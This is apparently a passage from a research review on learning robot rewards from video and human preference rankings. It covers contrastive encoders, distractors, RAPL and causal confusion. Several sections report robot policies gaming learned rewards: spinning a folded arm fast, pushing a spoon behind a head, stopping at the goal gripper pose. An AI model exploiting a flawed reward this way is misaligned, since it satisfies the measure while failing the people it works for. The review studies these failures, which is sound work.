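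Whether training keeps a distractor depends on how fast the distractor changes and on which frames the loss pushes apart. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on a million 17-frame videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. A second network was trained to predict each embedding from the previous embedding and the dot's movement. When the background changed at every frame, the encoder ignored it, and a single trained layer could recover the dot's position from the embedding. When each video had its own unchanging background, the embedding kept little information about the dot.

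Time-based training can keep irrelevant details because an embedding that simply copies a fixed background is perfectly predictable from frame to frame and different for every video, which is all the loss requires. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that this argument shows only that such an encoder reaches the minimum of the loss, not that training prefers it to a better one. The paper offers a stronger proof and adds that this proof does not distinguish a predictably moving distractor, such as a clock or a fan, from the background.

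Gulati and Nemenman (2026) in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* traced the failure to the negatives, the frames that a contrastive loss pushes away. They repeated the dot experiment and added one with film of a real pendulum. With negatives from other videos, a fixed noise pattern raised the error in reading out the dot's position or the pendulum's angle towards that of random guessing. With negatives from the same video, the error fell close to that of an encoder trained on the true values. The noise pattern is the same in every frame of a video, so the encoder can't use it to tell those frames apart.

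This fix worked least well for noise that drifted over roughly the length of the video, because the noise could no longer be distinguished from the dot by its pace alone. Longer videos reduced the remaining error but never removed it. A shadow that crosses the counter in the time it takes to cook a meal is an example of this kind of distractor.

R3M uses negatives from both the same video and other videos, so the encoder can lower its loss by recording which kitchen a frame comes from. Nair and colleagues crop the training images at random, but they crop all frames of a video identically, so the encoder never has to match two differently framed images from one video.

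VIP's loss compares frames only within a video. A background that stays the same adds nothing to the distances between the frames' embeddings, so the loss doesn't push the encoder to record the background or to remove it. Any trace of the background that remains in the embedding will still shift the reward if the goal photograph comes from a different room.

### Misra and colleagues' theorem

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) examines when video without any record of actions is enough to learn a useful representation. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of hidden states and receives an image at each step. The image determines the state, but may also show other things. Some of these vary independently from one step to the next, like camera static. Others, called exogenous noise, change over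 time by their own rules, without being affected by the agent's actions or affecting its state. The paper's examples of exogenous noise are geese walking in the background, leaves on the trees and lighting.

Misra and colleagues train an encoder on videos to give each image one of N labels. The encoder is called a decoder here because it recovers the state. They then freeze it and give a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm only its labels.

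Without exogenous noise, this works for two ways of learning from video. Forward modelling predicts a later image from the current label. Temporal contrastive learning judges whether two images come from the same video a given number of steps apart, or whether the second was taken from a different one. The guarantee needs four conditions:

- The videos visit every reachable state reasonably often.
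- The people or agents in them act on the state and not on noise.
- The networks can express the best possible predictor.
- Any two states lead to detectably different futures.

For forward modelling, the chance of mislabelling an image is then at most

(4S³H² / η²β) · √( ln(|F|·|Φ|/δ) / n )

where S is the number of states, H the length of an episode, η the lowest frequency of any reachable state, β the gap between the futures of different states, and n the number of videos. |F| and |Φ| are the numbers of candidate predictors and decoders, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many videos halve the bound. Temporal contrastive learning has the same guarantee with its own gap and its own set of predictors.

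No such general guarantee holds under exogenous noise. For any ε between 0 and 1, suppose any method learns a decoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) labels from video alone, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm sees only those labels. In some environment, the resulting policy will fall short of the best one by more than ε, however many videos and practice attempts are available. That same environment can be learned efficiently if the actions are recorded too.

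The proof's construction is like a row of lamps, one of which the agent controls. The other lamps flip on their own with probability 1/3, and in the videos the agent acts so that its lamp flips equally often. No amount of such video shows which lamp is the agent's, so the decoder has to keep track of nearly all of them. For ε = 0.01, the construction has 25 lamps and about 34 million possible images. Even a decoder with 17 million labels fails for some choice of the agent's lamp, although the only state that matters is whether that lamp is on or off.

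### What the theorem means for a reward

The theorem covers every method that learns from video alone, so neither a better time-based loss nor more footage of the same kind can guarantee that an encoder drops exogenous noise and keeps what matters for the task. But this is a worst-case result. It proves only that a bad environment exists, and the kitchens filmed for Ego4D may not resemble it. The theorem also doesn't cover R3M and LIV, which learn from text as well as video.

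The limit on the number of labels matters more. An embedding consists of real numbers, and 25 of them are enough to store the states of 25 lamps, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good policy built on such an embedding. The policy's trainable layers could learn by trial and error which lamp matters.

A distance-based reward can't do this. If the other 24 lamps are on or off at random, about 12 of them will differ from the goal photograph. Setting the right lamp shortens the distance from √13 to √12, which earns 0.14 instead of 1. Any other lamp that happens to switch to its setting in the photograph earns the same amount. Keeping everything gets around the theorem but leaves the reward sensitive to distractors.

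The theorem also limits what a policy can achieve when its only input is the decoder's output, so it does not apply to experiments such as Tian and colleagues', where the encoder supplies only the reward. It also does not predict how much a reward will change when the lighting changes, which has to be measured directly. Finally, a distractor is not always exogenous noise, because the robot's actions can affect it, as when the robot knocks over an irrelevant mug.

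### Experiments with drifting diamonds

Misra and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid world, where an agent looks for a key, and in two simple shooting games. They added exogenous noise by drawing ten coloured diamonds over each image, which started at random positions and moved along predictable paths. Forward modelling and temporal contrastive learning both worked until the diamonds were added. Forward modelling then got worse, especially in the grid world, and temporal contrastive learning failed completely. Images reconstructed from the contrastive embedding showed the diamonds but not the parts of the scene that the agent needed. Forward modelling worked well when the diamonds instead jumped to random places at every step.

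The paper explains the difference with a small example in which the agent's state and the noise each take two values, and both flip at every step. Swapping the state and the noise leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, so a decoder that records only the noise scores exactly as well as one that records only the state, however little of the image the noise affects. Forward modelling has to predict the whole next image, so it favours the state as long as the noise affects less than half of the image.

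A method that predicts the agent's actions from pairs of images did best throughout, because the diamonds' paths don't help predict the actions. Later work on inferring actions from video is consistent with this. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that true action labels for as little as 2.5 percent of the data markedly improved later performance. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes an earlier finding that methods for inferring actions from video may favour noise over the effects of actions when the noise varies more.

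Misra and colleagues tested none of the four encoders, and they used the learned embeddings in policies, not as rewards. Their contrastive method is closest to the part of R3M's loss that pushes apart frames from different videos. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism is real but not how strong it is in R3M, and they provide less evidence about VIP.

### The opposite fault: losing what stays constant

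Taking negatives only from the same video removes fixed backgrounds from the encoding, but it can also remove fixed information that matters. In *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels Using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) tried this on six simulated control tasks with changing backgrounds, colours and camera positions. Performance held up or improved on every task except one, in which an arm has to reach a target. The target stays in one place throughout an episode, so encoding its position did not help lower the loss, and the agent may have had no information about where to reach. Srivastava and colleagues call this a key limitation of contrastive learning and recommend using negatives from other episodes to capture such information.

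The same could happen with a goal-image reward. Suppose the goal image shows a red mug on a shelf and the robot puts a blue one there. A mug's colour doesn't change during a video, so an encoder trained only on comparisons within videos can ignore it and give full reward for the wrong mug. This preference blindness would come from the same choice of negatives that helps against fixed distractors.

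| How the feature behaves | Distractor | Relevant feature | Negatives from other videos | Negatives from the same video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant through a video | Wallpaper, camera mount | Colour of the mug, location of the target | Tend to keep it | Tend to drop it |
| Changes steadily | Moving shadow, drifting camera | Angle of the door | Tend to keep it | Tend to keep it |
| Random at every frame | Camera static | (Rare) | Tend to drop it | Tend to drop it |

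Neither choice of negatives separates the second column from the third. A loss can distinguish features by how they behave over time, but a relevant feature and an irrelevant one may behave the same way.

### When varied video removes a distractor

The argument that nuisances cancel out over varied video holds when a score treats brightness as progress, because the score rises when a lamp comes on and falls when daylight fades.

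Embedding distance doesn't depend on the direction of change. If the encoder records brightness, the distance to the last frame shrinks to zero as brightness approaches its final value, whether the scene is brightening or dimming. Clips with constant light don't discourage the encoder from recording brightness either, because brightness adds nothing to the distances in those clips. Brightness is a poor guide to time only in clips where the light flickers, or changes and then changes back. Varied video therefore discourages an encoder from recording distractors that come and go, but much less from recording those that drift in either direction.

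When the negatives come from other videos, a greater variety of fixed backgrounds can make the problem worse, because the background then identifies the video better. A kitchen, for example, is a better identifier in a collection with many different kitchens. Each of Sobal and colleagues' million sequences had its own background, and the encoder still recorded the background instead of the dot. Gulati and Nemenman found that using more videos or longer ones did not fix this as long as the negatives came from other videos.

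These were toy scenes with strong noise. In real videos of people at work, hands and objects often change more than anything else, which makes them a better guide to time than most distractors. An encoder's limited capacity can also help. Misra and colleagues suggest that learning from video may succeed when the agent's state predicts the next image better than any equally small amount of other information. In a crowded street, for example, an encoder can't represent every pedestrian, so tracking the agent may give the best predictions. This favours the task over many small, unrelated distractors, but not over a single large one, such as a shadow that covers half the table.

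Camera movement may be one of the nuisances that varied training data can't cancel, because they change with time in nearly every clip. In first-person video the camera is worn on the head, and people tend to turn towards whatever they are handling, whereas a robot's camera often stands still.

Multi-view TCN removes distractors using pairs of images that show the same moment under different conditions. Ordinary single-camera videos contain no such pairs, however varied the videos are.

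## The case for fine-tuning on human preference rankings

When a shadow and a door change in the same way over time, video alone cannot show which one matters. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, argue that this information has to come from the person the robot works for. They imagine a robot cleaning a kitchen counter, whose owner might want plates stacked by colour, cups moved one at a time, food scraps pushed in large groups, and the espresso machine left alone. If the owner instead stacks plates by size, colour is a distractor, and video from other kitchens cannot show which of these the owner prefers.

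Engineers usually adapt a pretrained encoder to a robot by training it further on a proxy task. The encoder might learn to predict the next image, to help a policy copy recorded actions, or to match corresponding moments across videos of the same task, which is called temporal cycle-consistency (TCC). Tian and colleagues argue that these tasks make spurious correlations worse because they don't use human feedback. TCC, for example, trains the encoder only to track progress, so it does little to make the encoder record whether the arm crossed a forbidden part of the counter.

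Tian and colleagues also argue that their method makes better use of people's time. In their later experiments on a real robot, collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. A direct preference reward model has to learn from such rankings both which features of an image matter and how to turn them into a reward. Tian and colleagues point out that there is already a standard way to do the second, which is to reward the robot for behaving similarly to behaviour the person likes. This works only if similarity is measured using the features the person cares about, so they use all the rankings to learn those features.

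### From a ranking to an embedding

RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning) starts from videos of a robot's good and bad attempts at the task. A person ranks them three at a time from best to worst. The encoder should place the best video in each set closer to the middle one than to the worst.

This requires a distance between whole videos, and RAPL uses the matching behind the optimal-transport reward. With f for the encoder, c for the mismatch between two embeddings and μ* for the cheapest matching plan, the distance is

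D(i, j) = Σₜ Σₛ μ*(t, s) · c(f(iₜ), f(jₛ))

where iₜ is frame t of video i and jₛ is frame s of video j. Every frame counts, so a video in which the arm pushes two objects one at a time can lie far from one in which it pushes them together, even if both end with the same image. The order of the frames does not count. A video played backwards is exactly as far from any other video as the original.

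The Bradley-Terry loss for one ranking then becomes

L = −log [ e^−D(i,j) / (e^−D(i,j) + e^−D(i,k)) ]

The 2024 paper has a minus sign in front of D, which would reward the wrong order. Its definition of similarity requires the version above. A ranking of three videos contains three pairwise comparisons, but this loss uses only one, namely which of the two lower-ranked videos is more like the best.

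A small example shows how such a loss can remove a distractor. Two numbers describe each video, how far apart the objects drift and how far a shadow moves. The distance between two videos is the difference in the first number plus b times the difference in the second. Both numbers are 0 in the best video, and the objects drift apart by 1 in the middle video and by 3 in the worst. In one ranking, the shadow moves by 2 in the worst video only. In another, it moves by 2 in the middle video only.

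With b = 1, the worst video is 4 units further from the best than the middle video is in one ranking, but no further in the other, and the average loss is about 0.36. With b = 0, the margin is 2 in both rankings and the average loss falls to about 0.13, so training lowers b, the shadow's weight. A time-based loss would not lower the weight of a shadow that drifts steadily through every video. Training on rankings lowers it here because the shadow moved in better and worse videos alike, and the method depends on this.

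### What the rankings change in the network

In both RAPL papers, the encoder is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained to classify the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Tian and colleagues replaced its classification layer with a linear layer that turns the network's 512 features into an embedding of 32 numbers. Training on the rankings changes only this layer's weights, of which there are about 16,000.

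A linear layer can amplify, mix or drop existing features, but it cannot create new ones. It can discard brightness and keep the position of a block if the two occupy separate directions among the 512 features, but if the photograph classifier blended them, no set of rankings will let the layer separate them. Training only this layer also limits overfitting, since retraining millions of weights on a few dozen rankings would probably overfit.

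RAPL starts from a network trained on photographs rather than from R3M, VIP or LIV. Its experiments compare the fine-tuned network with untuned alternatives, so they do not show how fine-tuning on the same rankings would affect R3M or VIP.

After training, Tian and colleagues use the embedding to compute an optimal-transport reward. They keep 10 videos of behaviour the person likes. After each attempt, they find the liked video most similar to the robot's own and reward each of the robot's frames according to how closely it matches frames in that video. The reward therefore depends on human judgment through both the rankings and the choice of liked videos.

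### Avoiding and grouping in X-Magical

The first experiments used X-Magical, a two-dimensional toy world where a simple agent pushes objects into a goal region. A simulated person ranked 150 random triplets of videos without error, using a reward function hidden from the agent. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and earned a high hidden reward, so delivering the objects in a way the person disliked counted as a failure.

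In the avoiding task, the hidden reward falls with the object's distance from the goal and drops by a further 2 whenever the object comes too close to a forbidden zone. In the grouping task it is

r* = −max(g₁, g₂) − s

where g₁ and g₂ are the objects' distances from the goal and s is the distance between them. Suppose both objects start 0.5 from the goal and 0.1 apart, for a reward of −0.6. Pushing both halfway raises the reward to −0.35. Pushing one all the way and leaving the other behind lowers it to about −1.0, because the larger distance has not changed and the objects are now half a unit apart.

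With RAPL's reward, agents succeeded about 80 percent of the time on the avoiding task and about 60 percent on the grouping task, roughly as often as agents trained on the hidden reward itself. They also learned faster, reaching 70 percent success on the avoiding task after 10 rounds of training, compared with 100 rounds with the hidden reward. The goal-image reward built on a TCC encoder, the earlier example of preference blindness, did worse. When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference, it eventually did about as well as RAPL.

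### A simulated arm with seven rewards to choose from

Tian and colleagues then moved the grouping task to the simulated table described earlier, where a Franka robot arm does the pushing and the policies differ only in their reward. Besides the hidden reward and the direct preference reward model, they compared RAPL with optimal-transport rewards on five other encoders:

- R3M as released, also a ResNet-18;
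- the ImageNet network as released;
- MVP, a larger network that learned from Ego4D and other video frames by filling in hidden patches;
- MVP after further training on images from the task;
- TCC, trained on 500 demonstrations of the task.

With RAPL's reward, the arm succeeded about 70 percent of the time, again close to the result with the hidden reward. With the same amount of training, none of the alternatives succeeded much more than 10 percent of the time. The comparison with ImageNet is the most informative because the two encoders differ only in the last layer. The comparison with TCC shows that plenty of in-domain video is not enough by itself.

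Plots of the matching plans suggest why. When RAPL matched an expert video frame by frame to another video the person liked, the largest weights lay along the diagonal. When the other video was one the person disliked, the weights spread out evenly, as they should if no part of it resembles the expert's behaviour. With TCC and MVP, the weights were spread out in both cases. Tian and colleagues explain that TCC encodes only progress, so it rewards the arm for delivering one object alone, and that MVP learned to reconstruct pixels, which may leave out higher-level relations. They don't offer a similar explanation for R3M, but its failure is not surprising, because Hu and colleagues had found that R3M was weak as an optimal-transport reward even on tasks where the only preference was to finish.

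Few rankings went a long way.

| Rankings used to train RAPL | Success at grouping, percent (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 150 | 70 |
| 100 | 65 |
| 50 | 58 |
| 25 | 45 |

Even with only 25 rankings, the success rate was several times that of the untuned encoders. But the rankings came from a simulated person who never hesitated or contradicted an earlier answer, so a real user will probably need to give more to get the same result.

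Tian and colleagues also trained RAPL on rankings of Franka videos and used its reward, without more rankings, to train a Kuka arm, which looks different. The Kuka learned about as well as it did from the hidden reward, while its success stayed near zero with the other learned rewards. In X-Magical, they used an encoder trained on videos of a short stick to train a longer one, and success at grouping rose from about 60 to 80 percent because the longer stick is better at holding objects together. The arm's appearance can change without making the push better or worse, so it counts as a distractor. These transfers are good evidence that rankings can produce a reward that tolerates one substantial visual change. They provide little evidence about changes in lighting or camera position, which stayed the same.

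### The clutter task

One task includes distractors by design. Two rectangular blocks and four cubes lie on the table in red, green and the same blue as the goal region. The simulated person wants the rectangular blocks pushed together into the region, regardless of colour. An encoder that groups objects by colour could easily confuse a red block with a red cube, or a blue cube with the region.

The task is also mechanically harder. The gripper cannot push a rectangular block steadily with its fingers, so the arm has to grasp one block and use it to push the other. The hidden reward subtracts a little for every cube that moves, so the cubes are partly relevant.

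After 150 rankings, RAPL's reward led to about 65 percent success, close to the hidden reward's success rate. The alternatives, including R3M, again stayed around 10 percent or below. On both this task and the grouping task, RAPL's reward also matched the hidden reward's ordering more closely than any alternative did.

Adding four cubes and irrelevant colours lowered RAPL's success rate by only about 5 percentage points, which is the best support in these papers for the view that rankings train an encoder to ignore distractors. The other encoders' low scores are much weaker evidence that distractors caused their failure, because they had already failed at about the same rate on the plain grouping task, which had no cubes. A success rate near zero cannot show how much harm the clutter did. Tian and colleagues also did not repaint the blocks in a fixed video and measure how much each reward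 changed. RAPL's policy received the objects' true positions, so its success shows that the reward was good enough to learn from, but not that the reward ignored colour.

### Twenty rankings on a real robot

Tian and colleagues extended the work in 2024 to a real Franka arm and a real user. The user had a preference about each of three tasks:

- lift a cup by its handle without touching the inside;
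- lift a bag of chips by its edge without crushing the middle;
- pick up a fork by its handle, not its tines, and set it gently in a bowl.

For each task, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations, some done in ways the user liked and others in ways the user disliked. They used these to train a Diffusion Policy, which produces motions by gradually refining random noise. The policy often completed the task in a way the user disliked. The user ranked 20 sets of videos of the policy, and RAPL learned an encoder from these rankings.

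Reinforcement learning on a physical arm is slow, so the reward did not train the policy directly. It ranked a further 200 sets of the policy's own attempts, and these synthetic rankings changed the policy through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but replaces the reward total for an attempt a with

α · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

where π(a) is the probability that the new policy assigns to the attempt, π₀(a) is the probability under the original policy, and α is a constant. Training makes the better attempt of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to where they began.

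The researchers then tested each finished policy on 15 random arrangements of the task. For each arrangement, the policy generated 100 possible motions, the researchers condensed these into four typical ones, and the arm carried out the most likely of the four. The user judged each result good or bad, and the alignment score is the share judged good. The last column of the table gives the total number of good results across the three tasks, or a range where the published scores are too rounded to recover the exact count.

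| Who or what ranked the attempts | Rankings by the user | Cup | Fork | Bag | Good results out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (untuned policy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12 |
| The user | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 29–31 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 29–31 |
| Direct preference reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 11–13 |
| Direct preference reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 22–23 |
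| TCC | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 16–17 |
| MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16–17 |
| R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7–8 |

A score from 15 attempts is imprecise. If a policy's true rate of good results is p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/15), or about 0.13 when p is one half. A more exact calculation, the Wilson interval, gives these 95 percent ranges for the true rate:

| Observed score | Good results out of 15 | Plausible true rate |
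|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 7 or 8 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.20 to 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0 to 0.20 |

On the cup, the ranges for RAPL's success rate of 0.8 and R3M's 0.4 overlap. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 6 percent of the time. For the fork and the bag, the figure is below 1 percent, so RAPL very probably did better than R3M there. RAPL's gain over the untuned policy is clear on the cup, where the figure is 0.3 percent, but not on the fork or the bag, where it is above 10 percent. Over all 45 attempts, RAPL's lead over both R3M and the untuned policy is far too large to attribute to chance.

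Its lead over the direct preference reward model with 60 rankings is less certain, at about 30 good results against 22 or 23. The match with the user's own 100 rankings also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. "Five times less human data" is therefore a fair description of the scores, but not a measured ratio. These calculations account only for chance variation across the 15 arrangements, not for variation from retraining a policy or having another user grade it.

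The study is quite an easy test of distractor sensitivity because each reward only had to put videos in the right order. Suppose a lamp is on in the two videos being compared but off in the liked video. The lamp may shrink the difference between their rewards, as in the earlier arithmetic, but the better video can still get the higher reward. Tian and colleagues randomised the starting state of the objects and the robot, but did not report varying the light, the background or the camera. The study mainly shows that 20 real rankings can correct preference blindness about how to hold a cup.

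### What the attention maps show

To see what RAPL had learned, Tian and colleagues drew attention maps, images in which brighter areas contribute more to the embedding. The method exploits the shape of the network. Before its last layer, ResNet-18 has a coarse grid of features, one list of 512 numbers F(x) for each cell x of the grid. The network averages these lists over the grid and multiplies the result by the weights W of the last layer. Averaging and multiplying can change places:

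embedding = W · mean[F(x)] = mean[W · F(x)]

The embedding is therefore the average of one 32-number contribution from each cell. The map shows the mean of each cell's 32 numbers.

Before training on rankings, the bright areas in RAPL's maps lay around the gripper. Afterwards, they lay on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region. The direct preference reward model was trained on the same 150 rankings, but the bright areas in its maps lay on the arm and the background. RAPL's maps kept their pattern on images of the Kuka arm, which is consistent with the successful transfer between robots.

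The maps are encouraging because they suggest a plausible reason for the success rates, but they show where the network draws information from, not which information. A block's colour and shape occupy the same cells, so a bright block in the clutter task would be equally consistent with an encoder that relies on shape and one that relies on colour. A cell can also look dark even though changing it could move the embedding a long way, because contributions of +5 to one number in the embedding and −5 to another add nothing to the mean.

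Brightness also describes a single image, whereas a reward depends on differences between images. A bright patch that never changes adds the same amount to every embedding and may do no harm, but a dim patch whose light flickers may do some. Tian and colleagues show two frames per encoder. They compare RAPL and the direct model but not R3M, so the maps cannot explain why R3M failed.

### Comparisons with VIP and LIV

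Neither RAPL paper used TCN, VIP or LIV as a baseline. TCC also learns from the timing of frames, but it aligns moments across demonstrations of one task, and its results do not apply to an encoder like VIP that learned from thousands of unrelated clips.

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later comparison. It trains a model built on CLIP that takes a video and an instruction and outputs a single score for the whole video. The model learned from rankings, but people did not supply them. For each of 45 Meta-World tasks, a hand-written program performed the task properly, stopped halfway, or moved at random, and the labels ranked proper attempts above halfway ones and halfway ones above random ones. The labels also ranked a video of the right task above a video of a different one, and treated two videos as equal if the instruction fitted neither.

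The researchers used R3M, VIP and LIV in two ways on five other Meta-World tasks. In the first, the encoder's score was the reward. In the second, the encoder only ranked 100 pairs of clips, and a separate model learned the reward from those rankings. VLP also worked the second way. R3M and LIV received the goal as a sentence, and VIP received it as an image. The figures are percentages averaged over the five tasks.

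| | R3M | VIP | LIV | VLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the score as reward | 38.5 | 59.4 | 47.5 | – |
| Success with the score used to rank pairs | 60.4 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 71.0 |
| Rankings that agree with the simulator's | 85.0 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 97.4 |

VLP's rankings were clearly the most accurate, which supports the idea that training on comparisons teaches something the released encoders lack. The success rates are weaker evidence. Policies trained on the simulator's own rankings succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, eight points less than policies trained on VLP's, although the two sets of rankings agreed on 97 percent of pairs. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may describe some tasks badly. Whatever the reason, if nearly identical labels can produce a gap that large, smaller gaps don't show much.

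VLP also had the advantage of training in the same simulator, on the same kind of table with the same arm, while R3M, VIP and LIV were used off the shelf. The paper's colour test changed the instruction, not the image. Accuracy was 97.0 percent whether the instruction named an object's colour correctly or wrongly. This would help a user who names the wrong colour by mistake, but if the model simply ignores colour words, it might not help one who wants the red drawer closed and not the blue one.

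In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) show more clearly how VIP fails. They use "preference" to mean how objects tend to move at each step when people perform a task, not a ranking. Their model predicts this motion from videos of people, and the robot earns reward when tracked points on the relevant objects move in the predicted direction. Each policy started from 10 demonstrations and practised on a real arm for 100 attempts.

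| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0 | 8.3 | 73.3 |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0 | 21.7 | 56.7 |

Practicing with VIP as the reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. The arm's position had become a proxy for the object's state. In one cloth-folding run, the arm skipped the first corner, went straight to the gripper's position in the goal image and stopped. In a failed attempt at the microwave, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway, and VIP still gave some reward although the door had not moved.

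This supports the diagnosis of Tian and colleagues more than their remedy. The motion reward improves on VIP without human rankings. It uses an object detector to help select the relevant objects in advance, and it subtracts the background's motion to correct for a moving head camera. The comparison is also between a model trained for each task and VIP, a general model that received only a goal image.

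Newer reward models increasingly combine comparisons with timing. *Robometer* (2026) trains one network on the sum of three losses, for predicting which of two attempts is better, how far along the task is at each frame, and whether the task is done. For expert demonstrations, the progress target is the frame's number divided by the length of the video, which relies on the same assumption about time that Tian and colleagues criticise. As Liang and colleagues note, the comparisons now come from many sources, including people, vision-language models, hand-written rewards and the order of frames, and "better" means something different for each. None of these later studies fine-tunes R3M, VIP or LIV on human rankings and compares the result with the original.

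## The case that rankings can teach distractors too

In the earlier shadow example, training on rankings lowered the shadow's weight b because the shadow moved in better and worse videos alike. Suppose instead that in nine rankings out of ten the shadow moves by 2 only in the worst video, and in the tenth it moves by 2 only in the middle video. In the nine rankings, the worst video is then 2 + 2b units further from the best than the middle video is, and in the tenth it is 2 − 2b units further. The average loss falls from about 0.13 at b = 0 to about 0.07 at b = 0.64, so the same training method now makes the embedding more sensitive to the shadow.

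Rankings can teach a model to rely on distractors because they record which video is better but not why. Using any feature that usually accompanies the better videos can lower the loss, whether or not the person ranking them cares about that feature. Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on such a feature instead of the true reason for the ranking.

### Red boxes in nine of ten preferred videos

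In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) imagine a person who wants a robot to fetch a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. Colour therefore explains the person's choices just as well as size does, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which of the two matters to the person.

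A few exceptions may not be enough either. Suppose the larger box is red in nine comparisons out of ten and blue in the tenth, and the person always prefers the video where the arm picks up the larger one. A reward that gives w points for picking up a red box and none for a blue one fits nine of the ten choices. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, at 0.33, when w is ln 9, or about 2.2.

A network that always recognised the larger box could bring the loss close to zero. But size is harder to judge from an image than colour, since a nearby small box can look bigger than a distant large one. If the network identifies the larger box only 85 percent of the time, the lowest loss it can reach with size alone is 0.42, which is higher than with colour alone. If it uses both features, and its errors about size have nothing to do with colour, the best weights are 2.2 for colour and 1.7 for size,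 so colour decides every case where the two disagree.

| Reward based on | Correct when 9 of 10 larger boxes are red | Correct when 9 of 10 larger boxes are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 10% |
| Size, as far as the network can judge it | 85% | 85% |
| Both | 90% | 10% |

The wrong reward would score higher than the right one on new comparisons from the same collection, by 90 percent to 85. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change this.

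In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built grid-world tasks to study this problem, some with the same nine-to-one ratio. In one, an agent has to pick up a key, which is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. In another, the agent has to cross a row of lava while carrying a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Calm water is a sign that the agent has reached the goal and stopped, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else.

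Over five runs of the lava task, standard preference learning earned an average of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because in some runs it learned the false goal. When Chen, Toyer and Shkurti had their method choose the most informative attempts and place each one in a complete ordering, the average rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. On the key task, where the false cue was colour, the change made little difference (11.5 against 10.6).

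### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of the problem. Its reward networks received numbers, such as positions and joint angles, instead of images, so the results do not test R3M or any other encoder. However, this set-up let the researchers know exactly which inputs affected the true reward and remove the others.

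Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get attempts of varying quality, they made an expert policy act at random some of the time. They ranked the attempts by the true reward, trained a network on 52,326 comparisons, and used its output to train a new policy. The figures are percentages.

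| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learning algorithm was not at fault, because it had found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly. In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the scores were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

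That behaviour was to fold the arm and spin it very fast. In the training data, faster attempts had slightly higher true rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. A weight of, say, 0.01 per unit of speed adds only 0.05 to the predicted reward at a speed of 5, too little to change the result of many comparisons, but it adds 5 at a speed of 500. High accuracy on attempts like those in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a reward will remain accurate once a robot starts searching for ways to increase it.

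The feeding task failed for a different reason. Nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth ranked them about as well as the actual distance did. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. The spoon's position matters to the task, so the reward used a relevant feature incorrectly rather than relying on a distractor.

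The clearest evidence about distractors comes from experiments that removed them. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target and on the force the arm uses. The joint angles, their speeds and the target's coordinates are distractors because they do not directly affect it. Policies got worse almost in proportion to how many of these distractors Tien and colleagues left in the input, and removing them all improved performance greatly. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, as expected if the main false cue there was a relevant feature.

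### Noise, network size and more data

When people rank videos, their mistakes can hide the few comparisons that would expose a false cue. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and therefore sometimes picked the worse of two similar attempts. This user mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the pairs, but the resulting policies were much worse than with a perfect user. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, since it was at least as high as with the perfect user. Adding more comparisons from this simulated user made the policies even worse, although the share of errors hardly changed.

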